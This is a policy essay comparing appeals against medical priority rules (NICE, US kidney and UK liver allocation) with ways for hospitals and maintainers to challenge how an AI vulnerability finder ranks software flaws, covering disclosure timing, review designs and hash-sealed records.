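Duties without matching rights can still protect people, as Gaikwad and colleagues acknowledge. CISA requires federal agencies to fix some flaws within three days, and no citizen needs to sue for that to happen. But officials or companies may treat a published list as proof that people are protected. Gaikwad and colleagues call this "legitimacy before protection" and present it as a risk to test, not as something they have shown. Their test would also work for a finder. If a hospital complained about its place in the queue and the company answered by pointing to its public dashboard, the company would be using the dashboard as a substitute for a reply.

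The table sets out the routes open to each claimant at present.

| Claimant | Against a US agency | Against an AI company in the US | In the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital before an attack | Can petition for a different rule; a suit over one ranking would probably fail | No clear route | Can complain to an authority, but only about a breach of the law |
| Hospital after an attack | Damages unlikely, because ranking involves policy judgement | Negligence, with serious doubts about duty and causation | Contract or national negligence law; no GDPR claim of its own |
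| Patient after an attack | Same barrier as the hospital | Negligence, strongest if she was physically injured; a suit against the hospital is easier | Compensation from the hospital under the GDPR, or from the software's maker for some losses |
| Association of hospitals | Can petition; to sue, it must usually identify a member at risk | No clear route before an attack | Depends on national law; Dutch law is among the more open |
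| Volunteer maintainer | Can petition | Can dispute severity under company policy, which isn't a legal right | GDPR Article 22, if software alone made an important decision about him personally |
| Health ministry outside the US and EU | No damages for harm suffered abroad | Negligence, but a judge may send the case to another country | Little, unless the finder or the software's maker is based there |

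## What happened when medical priorities could be challenged

Health services have ranked people for scarce treatment for decades, sometimes by algorithm, and some let patients or their representatives dispute the result. Their experience is the best evidence on whether a right to object, which the rural hospital lacks, would improve a ranking. In several cases objections corrected serious mistakes, but often years after someone had first pointed them out.

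### Four conditions for fair rationing

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin started from the fact that reasonable people disagree about rationing. Some would treat the sickest first, others would save the most years of life, and neither side can prove the other wrong. Daniels and Sabin therefore asked what kind of process would give the losers good reason to accept the result. Their answer, which they called "accountability for reasonableness", has four conditions:

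- Publicity: anyone can read the decision and the reasons for it.
- Relevance: the reasons explain how the decision-maker is trying to meet people's varied needs with limited resources.
- Appeal and revision: people can dispute a decision, and the decision-maker can change it.
- Enforcement: a regulator, or the organisation itself, makes sure that the process meets the other three conditions.

They included appeals partly because nobody who writes a rule can foresee every case. A patient whose illness doesn't fit the rule's assumptions may be the first to notice, and her appeal brings that information to people who can use it. An appeal can also help later patients if it leads to a better rule.

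Critics object that a process can meet all four conditions and still produce an unfair order. Suppose a health service ranks patients by how soon they could return to work. It publishes the rule, explains that the extra taxes will pay for more care, and hears every appeal. It rejects the appeals because it applied the rule correctly, and retired and disabled people always come last. Daniels and Sabin could reply that earning power isn't a relevant reason, but people disagree about which reasons are relevant, just as they disagree about rationing.

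The critics are right that no procedure can replace a judgement about what is fair. The conditions are still a useful minimum, because without them an unfair rule can last for years before anyone outside notices. Anthropic partly meets them. It publishes its disclosure policy and lets maintainers dispute severity, but operators cannot appeal and no outsider enforces the policy. Gold Eagle fails the publicity condition because it hasn't published its criteria.

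### Appeals at NICE

NICE, the body that advises England's health service, comes closer to meeting the conditions. Only "consultees" can appeal against its final draft guidance, according to NICE's *Who can lodge an appeal and on what grounds?* Consultees include the company behind the treatment, national groups for patients and carers, professional bodies and parts of the NHS. An individual patient can't appeal, and an organisation has to become a consultee before the final draft comes out.

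NICE's *Technology appraisal and highly specialised technologies appeals* lists only three grounds for appeal: that NICE acted unfairly, that it exceeded its powers, or that its recommendation is unreasonable given the evidence. The panel doesn't rehear the whole case. Under similar grounds, a hospital could win by showing that a finder had failed to account for evidence that attackers didn't need a password. A rule that ranked software by number of users would be harder to overturn, both on these grounds and before a panel like ICANN's.

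NICE says each appeal panel has five members. Four are independent of NICE, and one of those four is a patient representative. Consultees have 15 working days to appeal. If they win, NICE aims to review the panel's decision within 15 working days and normally publishes it within another 10. The original committee then reconsiders its guidance. The appeal window, review and publication can take eight weeks in all, not counting the hearing or the committee's new meeting.

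NICE has shortened the appeal process for cases where delay keeps a treatment from patients. If the draft recommends a treatment, consultees have only five working days to say that they may appeal. If none says so, patients can get the treatment two weeks sooner, according to the trade body BIVDA. When NICE rejects a treatment, appellants still get the full period.

A right of appeal is much less useful if the appellant can't test the calculation behind the decision. In 2006, NICE restricted the use of certain dementia drugs. It gave Eisai, one of the manufacturers, a read-only copy of the spreadsheet it had used to estimate the drugs' value for money. Eisai's appeal to NICE failed, but in 2008 the Court of Appeal ruled that NICE had acted unfairly because the company couldn't change the assumptions and see how the results changed. NICE then released a working copy, but didn't lift the restriction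 until 2011. Similarly, a hospital that doubts an EPSS score can read the score but can't recalculate it.

NICE also asked members of the public about the values behind its decisions. In 2002, it set up a Citizens Council of 30 people, which considered questions such as whether a patient's age should matter. In 2006, most members wanted NICE to make some exceptions for identifiable people in immediate danger of death, known as the rule of rescue. NICE declined, because the money would have come from the care of anonymous patients who may have nobody to argue for them. It later stopped convening the council, and now runs separate public discussions under the name NICE Listens.

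### Rewriting the American kidney rules in public

About 100,000 Americans are waiting for a kidney, and software ranks them whenever someone donates one without naming a recipient. In *Voices in the Code*, the scholar David Robinson tells how patients, surgeons, data scientists and officials rewrote the ranking between 2004 and 2014. He described one of the main disputes in a panel discussion that Hendrix (2023) published under the same title.

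In February 2007, hundreds of people, including transplant recipients and living donors, met in Dallas to discuss a plan for getting the most extra years of life from the available kidneys. An outside auditing group had projected that the share of kidneys going to people in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, while the share going to people in their fifties would fall by about half.

Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited kidney disease, spoke against the plan. He had run marathons and followed his doctors' advice for decades, so his kidneys had lasted longer than they might have. He said the new rule would have given him a much better chance of a transplant if they had failed when he was young. Many other patients and advocates thought the plan unfair, and the organisers dropped it.

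The next plan would have matched the youngest kidneys with the youngest recipients. The government objected that this broke the Age Discrimination Act, according to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020). The compromise rules that took effect in 2014 increased the total years of life gained without greatly changing any age group's chances of getting a kidney.

New rules for kidney transplants also changed how waiting time was counted. A patient's wait used to begin when a doctor put her on the list, which favoured people who saw specialists early, a disproportionately white group. The new rules counted from when she needed dialysis, even if she joined the list later. The gap in transplant rates between racial groups then narrowed. An organisation that uses an AI model to find software flaws could similarly count each flaw's wait from the day the model found it, so that clinics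 wouldn't have their waiting time undercounted because nobody had reported their problem.

Robinson thinks the public debate over kidney allocation worked partly because somebody paid for charts, plain-language summaries and annual audits. Participants also changed one another's minds about what was fair. But they hardly discussed geography, although waiting times could be 20 times longer in one district than in another. In 2017, Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over the district boundaries used to allocate lungs. Under those boundaries, a lung in New Jersey could go to a less urgent patient there before it was offered to her. Her lawsuit led to new boundaries in far less time than the ten years of meetings it took to produce new kidney rules.

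A successful challenge can also move the harm to people who weren't part of the dispute. Patients in New York and California were among those who sued over the geographic boundaries used to allocate donor livers, and the national transplant network changed its liver rules in 2020. Carollo (2023) found that both states then made big gains, while transplants fell sharply in some Southern and Midwestern states with higher death rates from liver disease.

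Even a carefully negotiated order protects patients only if the people who allocate organs follow it. Bioethics Today's *AOOS Reflects an Opportunity for Better, Inclusive, Policy-Making* reports that the share of kidneys given to someone outside the published order rose from 2% to 20% within a few years. Defenders of the practice say it saves kidneys that would otherwise go to waste. But a patient who is passed over gets little benefit from having helped write the rules. A hospital that won a new priority rule from a finder would also risk the rule not being followed.

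### The race-adjusted kidney test

Doctors estimate how well a patient's kidneys work from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in the blood. For years, common formulas included an adjustment for Black patients. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) explains that this adjustment made a Black patient's kidneys appear healthier than those of a white patient with the same blood result, age and sex.

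The adjustment made some patients start building up waiting time later. A patient who wasn't yet on dialysis could start only when the estimate fell to about 20. One widely used formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients. With an unadjusted estimate of 18, a white patient qualified at once, but a Black patient's estimate became 18 × 1.159 ≈ 20.9, so he had to wait until his kidneys got worse.

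Medical students and doctors campaigned against the adjustment, and several hospitals dropped it before the national rules changed. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the rules for American transplants, banned it from its policies in July 2022. The ban protected future patients but did not restore the waiting time that thousands of people on the list had already lost. Two OPTN committees, one of them responsible for minority affairs, proposed restoring that time.

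The first draft of the waiting time policy encouraged hospitals to take part but didn't require it. The final version required every kidney transplant programme to find the Black patients on its list whom the old race-based formula had delayed and to apply for a correction, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Programmes also had to write to all their kidney patients twice, including once before checking the list. Precious McCowan, a kidney recipient, sat on the kidney committee.

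HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that 21,119 patients had kidney transplant waiting time restored from January 2023 to June 2025, with a median gain of 1.7 years. They regained 51,061 years in total, an average of about 2.4 years each, so some had lost far more than the median. The start of the policy coincided with an increase of 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings among Black patients. The rate for other patients didn't change significantly, so any loss to them was too small or too thinly spread for the study to detect.

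ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* reports that the gains have since stalled. After the initial rise, transplant rates fell at the same pace for Black patients and other patients, which suggests that the correction wasn't at fault. A bigger limitation is that the policy covered only people already on the list. It did nothing for a Black patient whose doctor had relied on the same formula and never referred him. Doctors also complained in JAMA that patients are still shut out of the hospital committees that decide who joins the list, according to OpenNotes' *JAMA Viewpoint calls for greater transparency in organ transplant selection committees* (2025). Similarly, a fairer order for fixing software flaws can't help a program that nobody scans.

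### The UK liver score

The score the UK uses to allocate donated livers put younger patients at a disadvantage, a problem that a patient group had predicted before the scheme began. Until 2018, livers went to regional transplant centres, which ranked their own patients by need. A national scheme then took over the allocation of about half of all donated livers. According to the British Liver Trust, a charity, its designers chose to give livers to the people who would gain the most extra life, rather than to the sickest or to those who would live longest after a transplant.

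For each liver, the scheme's software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for everyone on the list who qualifies for the calculation:

Score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The person with the highest score gets the first offer. The calculation uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient. But it counts only the next five years, because the designers lacked data for longer periods, according to Narayanan, Wang and colleagues, in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*

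The cap leaves most of what a young person would gain out of the score. Researchers tested the score on the records of 1,808 patients from Edinburgh's transplant unit, using synthetic data to fill in the rest. The two age groups in the table were about equally ill by the usual measures.

| Median prediction | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
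| Days alive with a transplant, up to five years | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

With a transplant, both groups would survive for most of the five years, so their scores differ almost entirely because of how soon they would die without one. If the younger patient would live another 35 years with a new liver and the older patient another 15, a lifetime calculation would give gains of about 33 and 14 years, which would reverse the order and put the younger patient first.

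The patient group told the health service in 2015 that the five-year cap "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger people, but the scheme went ahead with it. The scheme also had a different fault, which made patients with liver cancer appear likely to live longer than otherwise identical patients without the cancer. For about three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. The scheme's own monitoring led to a correction of this fault in 2022, but the cap stayed.

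The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the Financial Times reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. She had learned of the score by accident, and staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it. She found that her doctors couldn't override it and she couldn't appeal. She worked out how it treated her from an online calculator that the surgeon Ewen Harrison and his team had built. NHS figures later showed that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60, according to TechInformed's *Calls to tweak NHS liver transplant algorithm*.

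One specialist told the newspaper that people under 45 couldn't score high enough to get priority, which was an exaggeration. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, replied that in three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they had the highest score, and another 285 had received them by other routes. The scheme also reduced deaths on the waiting list and made death rates more equal across age groups, so simply reversing the rule would put some older patients back in danger.

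The lack of an appeal is odd because British liver patients could already appeal at an earlier stage. Since 2011, a national panel has considered people who fall outside the usual criteria for joining the transplant list. *The UK National Appeals Panel Safely Extends Access to Liver Transplantation* (Hakeem, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel received 149 appeals by 2020 and turned down about 14%. Of the adults who received a transplant after appealing, 90% were alive five years later, so the panel doesn't seem to have given livers to patients who were unlikely to benefit. But about 15 appeals a year are far easier to handle than appeals from everyone who dislikes their score.

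In April 2025, seven patient groups asked NHS Blood and Transplant to reconsider the age weighting, take quality of life into account and make the calculation easier to check. Their joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), received 103 signatures in a week. PSC Support's *NLOS* reports that the official review largely agreed, and that by September its draft recommended a score based on need, an end to using age without adjustment, a tool for calculating scores and an appeals process. PSC Support was pleased but complained that changes agreed earlier had been delayed for more than five years.

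In December, Derek Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete. One of the two people he named to lead the changes was Ian Rowe, who had co-signed a letter criticising the score in *The Lancet* two years earlier. Ten years had passed between the first warning and the health service's plan to fix the problem.

Public pressure has also changed how the UK allocates donor hearts. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that from the following week children would get much higher priority for suitable hearts from adult donors. Urgently ill children had been waiting up to five times as long as urgently ill adults, according to The News International's *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash* (2026). Doctors and families had campaigned for the change, and members of parliament had debated it the previous month. The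 service expects a third more children to get transplants, though some adults will presumably wait longer.

Americans rejected a kidney plan because it favoured the young, and British patients objected to a liver score because it favoured the old, so these cases don't point to one fair rule about age. But in both countries critics found effects that the general aim of saving lives had concealed, and officials could no longer treat the choice as purely technical. The cases can't show how often challenges succeed, because failed ones rarely make the news.

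### Patients and software users compared

A liver patient knows she is ill and waiting, even if nobody has told her about the score, but the rural hospital may not know that its records program has a flaw. Patients with the same disease can also find one another through charities, which is how seven groups came to sign one statement. Clinics that share a program may have no organisation like this to connect them, and their patients almost certainly have none.

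Transplant services can publish their rules and waiting times, and tell each patient her score, without making anyone's disease worse. Attackers would exploit a published list of unfixed flaws. Medical services can also check their predictions against records of who died and who survived, while nobody has a complete record of attacks. But mistakes in a software queue are easier to correct before an attack than mistakes in allocating organs. A liver can save only one or two people, while a patch protects everyone who installs it, and moving one flaw forward usually only delays the fix for another.

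The kidney correction is a particularly useful precedent because hospitals had to search their own lists and restore the lost time, whether or not patients had discovered the mistake. A finder that learned its model had underrated flaws in medical software could likewise have a duty to rerate every such flaw in the queue. This would help the rural hospital even if it never learned that it had been waiting.

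Outsiders could test a ranking whose contents are secret with a tool like Harrison's calculator, which let Meredith see the effect of changing her age without seeing other patients' records. A finder could provide a similar tool for invented flaws. An association of hospitals could enter an invented flaw in a records program with forty users, then change the number to 40,000 and see how far the flaw moved in the ranking. The association could use the results to challenge the ranking rule without seeing any real flaws.

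The chart in Dallas would be just as easy to copy. A finder could test a proposed rule on old flaws, as a citizens' panel might, and publish how long hospitals, banks and water utilities would have waited under it. It should repeat the test after each successful challenge, since the American liver rules showed that a lawsuit can help those who bring it but harm people who are already worse off.

But publishing such figures and inviting comments isn't enough. The patient group explained the problem clearly in its 2015 comments, and the scheme still began with the cap in place. If the health service had been obliged to answer with figures for each age group, it would have had to either change the score or publicly defend the score's effect on younger patients. A finder should have to give the same kind of answer to a hospital association that objects to its rule.

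## Whether challenges can be fast and keep secrets

Delay and leaks are the most serious practical objections to giving many people the right to contest priorities. A finder needs time to consider a hospital's challenge, and attackers can use that time too. The finder's answer may also help attackers. If it explains that a flaw in a records program ranks low because an attacker would need a password, every reader learns that the program has a flaw and roughly where to look.

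### How fast attackers and defenders move

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) covers 495 flaws for which the first evidence of attacks appeared in the first half of 2026.

| Time from publication to first evidence of attack | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days | 75 | 15% |
| 32 days to a year | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year | 148 | 30% |

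The median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. The top row probably overstates how often attackers exploit a flaw before defenders have heard of it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* explains that some flaws appear in public advisories before they get a catalogue number. Flaws that AI helped to find don't seem more dangerous than others. Attackers had exploited 14 (1.3%) of the 1,061 such flaws that VulnCheck could identify.

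The times are shorter for flaws on CISA's much smaller list of exploited flaws. The median time from publication to listing fell from 8.5 days to five in 2025, according to figures from the security firm Rapid7 in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Enabled Adversaries Compress Time-to-Exploit Following Vulnerability Disclosure*. A seven-day hearing would therefore be too slow for some flaws but harmless for many others.

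All these figures count from publication, but the flaw in the hospital's records program is still secret, so attackers would have to find it themselves, which they might. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck noted that in another case, the security firm Aisle had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, well before Anthropic's report. If defenders keep finding the same flaws, attackers probably do too, though nobody knows how often.

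Defenders are slow by comparison. Anthropic reported that patching a serious flaw took two weeks on average, and operators still have to install the patch after that. CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully in 2025, up from 32 the year before. They had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that CISA lists as exploited, down from 38%.

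A two-day review would add little to a process that already takes about two months, and nothing if it took place while the flaw was waiting for someone to look at it. That wait can be long. The software security firm Chainguard says in *The Flood is Coming And The Pipes Were Already Full* (The Hacker News, 2026) that its scanning programme had taken in more than 40,000 findings since June, and that the bottleneck was responsible disclosure rather than writing fixes. Delay is a strong objection only when a challenge would hold up work that has started or is about to start.

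### Patches that break things

Speed can also harm the maintainers who have to fix the flaws. The maintainers who asked Anthropic to slow down wanted more time to design patches, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports. Even good tools produce reports that take work to check. The curl project received five findings from Mythos, and Garrity recounts that three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. A maintainer under pressure to fix all five at once would have had less time to fix the vulnerability properly.

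The evidence that rushed patches do damage varies greatly across the outages of November 2026, although these outages are often cited as proof.

| Outage | Published explanation | Evidence of a link to security patches |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365, 12 November | A defect in a July fix, a surge of traffic and servers already offline | Weak; Microsoft didn't immediately say what the July fix was for |
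| US air traffic network, 13 November | Two sites flooded the network with data, one of them while a contractor was installing a router | Nothing specific |
| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | A software bug that affected internal hardware | A senator's office and unnamed sources |
| NSA's classified network, 17 November | Routine maintenance | A public statement by the director of national intelligence |

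The NSA case is the clearest. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said patching after October's alert about flaws in PHP had caused some systems to "not come back up", and that this had happened at the NSA. *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's classified communications network appeared to be working again by 20 November.

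A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner blamed the banks' outages on botched patches, according to *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026). *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that bank executives and the NSA had told members of Congress the same thing about the week's outages. But *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a blog post that collected the reporting up to 18 November, found explicit evidence of vulnerability patching only for the NSA. It is too early to blame the whole series of outages on haste.

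The mechanism is still believable, given how many fixes now arrive at once. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, a non-profit, told Forlini that security staff "don't always have time to fully test every update". But he thinks the disruption is worth it, and compares it to closing a bridge to repair a crack.

A hospital might want to use a challenge to delay a patch. If a bad patch takes its records system offline for a day, patients lose appointments just as they would in an attack. A procedure that only lets operators ask for faster repairs would exclude reasonable requests for delay.

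### The cost of a seven-day hold

Suppose a maintainer is about to fix flaw A, and a group of clinics argues that flaw B should come first. A reviewer needs seven days to decide. If the maintainer stops work on A for those seven days, attackers have a 1% chance each day of exploiting it, and an attack would cause a loss of 1,000 units. The expected cost of the hold is:

1,000 × (1 − 0.99^7) ≈ 68

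If one challenge in ten succeeds and each success saves 400, the expected gain from a hold is 0.1 × 400 = 40. The hold loses more than that, so the maintainer should keep working during the challenge. If three in ten succeed, the expected gain is 120, which can justify a hold. The gain equals the loss when about 17% of challenges succeed.

Even at three in ten, a hold makes sense only if the saving depends on it. The maintainer could carry on with A and switch to B as soon as the clinics won, which would preserve much of the 400 without harming A's users. Holds are more useful for steps that nobody can undo, such as a finder publishing technical details, than for work on a patch, which a maintainer can put aside half-written. A hospital that needs another week to protect its infusion pumps therefore has a better case for delaying publication than for stopping a repair.

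The 1% daily figure is also high, since it amounts to a 26% chance of attack over 30 days. Cisco Talos (2026) found that 95% of about 3,700 published flaws with severity scores of 9 or more had an EPSS probability below 5%. A 5% chance over 30 days is about 0.17% a day, which would reduce the cost of the hold from 68 to 12. A success rate of one in ten would then be enough. But EPSS doesn't cover secret flaws, so a reviewer would have to guess the daily risk, and a wrong guess could reverse the answer.

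Nobody knows how often challenges would succeed, either. Severity ratings do often change on review. According to Garrity, among the findings in Anthropic's ledger that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Most of the changes were downward, which suggests that maintainers would win many challenges but is little guide to how hospitals would do.

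The sum leaves out who gains and who loses. The clinics get the 400, while A's users bear the 68 and may never learn that there was a hearing. It also omits the reviewer's hours, which could have gone to checking other flaws, and the chance that somebody leaks A or B during the dispute. The daily risk may not stay constant, since it can jump when someone publishes an exploit. Other omitted factors favour the challengers. A week's pause might give the maintainer time to test a patch that would have caused an outage, and a challenge that exposes a bad rule can improve thousands of later rankings.

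These gaps are too large for a reviewer to do the calculation for every case. A sensible default would be to continue work during a challenge but allow a short hold on steps that can't be reversed. The hold would not be available if attackers are already exploiting the flaw.

### Five designs for review

Secrecy limits how many people can take part before a patch exists. Suppose each person who learns about a flaw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it, independently of the others. The chance of a leak is then about 0.5% if the finder tells five representatives, and more than 99% if it tells 5,000 operators. Sharing flaws confidentially with a few people is already normal practice. According to the Hacker News article, Chainguard handles its most dangerous findings under embargo and chose about 50 low-risk ones for its first public disclosures.

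The table compares five ways to hear challenges. The deadlines are suggestions.

| Design | Who has standing | What they see | Deadline | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to the published rule | Any operator, maintainer or association, in any country | The rule, and how it would have ordered old flaws | 30 days to object, then 30 for an answer | A changed rule, or published reasons for keeping it |
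| Confidential review | A few cleared representatives whom operators elect | Unpatched flaws in their members' software, with ratings and ranks | 2 days | A new rating or place in the queue |
| Challenge while work continues | Any operator or maintainer with evidence | A receipt at first, and reasons after disclosure | 2 days to consider the evidence | A corrected rating, without stopping repairs |
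| Review after disclosure | Anyone the flaw exposed, including patients | The full record of the decision | 60 days | A published finding, and changes to the rule or process |
| Ombudsman | Anyone can complain, and the ombudsman can start a case alone | The whole queue, in confidence | 14 days for a first decision | A new rating for every flaw that the same mistake affected |

A challenge to a rule needs no secret information and can happen before any urgent case arises. CISA's June directive left time for such a challenge. CyberScoop reports that agencies had 60 days to update their procedures and 180 days to start meeting the deadlines. CISA could have used part of that time to hear from operators who thought the directive's four tests ignored harm to patients. An eight-week procedure like NICE's would be acceptable for challenging a rule, but too slow for a dispute over a single flaw that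 attackers might exploit next week.

Only confidential review and the ombudsman can help a hospital that doesn't know about its flaw. A representative who worked for a hospital would be tempted to quietly protect it before the others, so representatives would need to promise not to act on what they learned until their members could. A government that also collects flaws for spying shouldn't decide alone who gets clearance.

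An operator could send evidence directly to a finder, but if the finder replied only when it knew of a flaw in the program, any reply would reveal that one existed. The finder should therefore send everyone the same receipt and attach the evidence to any finding it has, or later makes, about that program. For example, a hospital could report that forty clinics run its records program and that all of them expose it to the internet. The hospital wouldn't need to know about a flaw to do this, and an attacker who sent a fake report would learn nothing from the receipt. Finders would have to check the evidence, because a vendor could exaggerate to get its product fixed sooner.

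Review after disclosure can be much more open, but the United States has little of it now. The government's Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major incidents, has had no members since January 2025. Hanson (2026) adds in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* that the board could never compel anyone to give evidence, and that only the president, the homeland security secretary or CISA's director could assign it a case, so a hospital had no way to start a review. Two proposals from the autumn would create new investigation boards, one with subpoena power, but Congress must pass a bill by 3 January 2027 or start again. A new board would be more useful to operators if an association could ask for an investigation and get a reasoned answer.

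An ombudsman would be best suited to handle a mistake that affects the priority of many flaws at once, such as treating missing user data as zero users. After a single complaint, the ombudsman could order a general correction, like the one American transplant programmes had to make to their waiting lists.

Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, would test such procedures by whether a person affected by an AI-backed decision can see how to challenge it, get "a prompt and impartial reconsideration", and receive an explanation and remedy that fit the publicly stated rules. Abiri also wants short published deadlines, a rule that silence doesn't automatically count as refusal, and reviewers who can access the record without the company's permission. A company's internal appeal unit could hear the first challenge if an outside ombudsman, tribunal or regulator could hear a further appeal.

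None of the five designs passes the whole test alone when the flaw is secret. Confidential review is prompt but gives the hospital no explanation. Review after disclosure provides an explanation but may come after an attack. Using both could pass if the test allows the explanation to come later than the reconsideration. That delay is a fair concession to secrecy if it has a fixed end, such as 30 days after most operators have installed the patch.

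Abiri is concerned with whether people accept a system's authority as rightful, which is different from whether the system ranks flaws well. A polite and impartial procedure might win the hospitals' trust while leaving their software exposed. Abiri partly guards against this by asking for regular reviews of recurring problems and a public register of appeals, outcomes and resulting rule changes. Outsiders could use the register to check whether appeals changed anything.

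### What Anthropic's sealed records can prove

A later review depends on accurate records, and a finder whose ranking went wrong has a reason to alter them. The fingerprints, or hashes, in Anthropic's public ledger limit the company's ability to do so. To make one, the company writes a record of the finding in a fixed format and runs it through SHA-3-512, a standard hashing procedure. The same document always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can feasibly work backwards from the hash to the document.

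Anthropic publishes the hash first and the record after the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then compute the record's hash and compare it with the published one. If they match, the record is the one Anthropic sealed. According to Anthropic's guide, the record includes the affected program, the time of discovery, a technical description, steps to reproduce the flaw, and the severity ratings from Claude and the outside firm. Fields are blank where the company didn't have the information or chose not to include it. If a firm later changes its rating, the public page shows the new rating beside the sealed one.

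Suppose attackers use a flaw against the rural hospital in March, and the sealed record shows that Claude had rated the flaw low the previous October. Anthropic couldn't pretend that the rating had been high. The hospital's association would have reliable evidence of what the model had concluded, and could compare it with what the hospital knew about its own use of the program.

The dates are less reliable. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date the company computed the hash or first listed it. Outsiders can prove only that a record existed by the time they saw its hash. VulnCheck complained in July that the ledger hadn't grown since its launch in May, when it had 1,611 entries, and Garrity later warned that infrequent bulk updates made its dates misleading. Independent copies help establish dates. For instance, a message on a public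 mailing list preserves Anthropic's count of 1,596 disclosed flaws on 22 May. An outside body could save each new version of the ledger on the day it appears.

A larger gap is that the ledger covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. On 2 November it had 7,349 entries, including withdrawn ones and duplicates, compared with 37,966 candidates, so at least four in five candidates had no entry. If nobody had reviewed flaw number 2,100, it would probably have had no hash, and the hospital could not have used the ledger to learn how long ago Claude had found it.

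The sealed record also has no field for a flaw's rank, the priority rule in force, the reason for a delay or any warnings from operators. Garrity could use the published dates to find the 18 flaws that maintainers patched before Anthropic reported them, but not to tell whether each report was late because the reviewers were busy, because Claude had rated the flaw too low or because the maintainer had asked for fewer reports. A hospital would have grounds to challenge a mistaken rating, but a request from an overworked maintainer might be a good reason to wait.

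Anthropic could fix much of this by sealing a short record for every candidate each month, giving its rank, the version of the rule and the reason it was still waiting. Short records are easier to guess than long ones, because an attacker could hash every likely combination of program and rank and look for a match. Adding a long random number to each record, and revealing it only with the record, would prevent that. A finder could still give a misleading reason, but it would have to do so before it knew whether anyone would be attacked.
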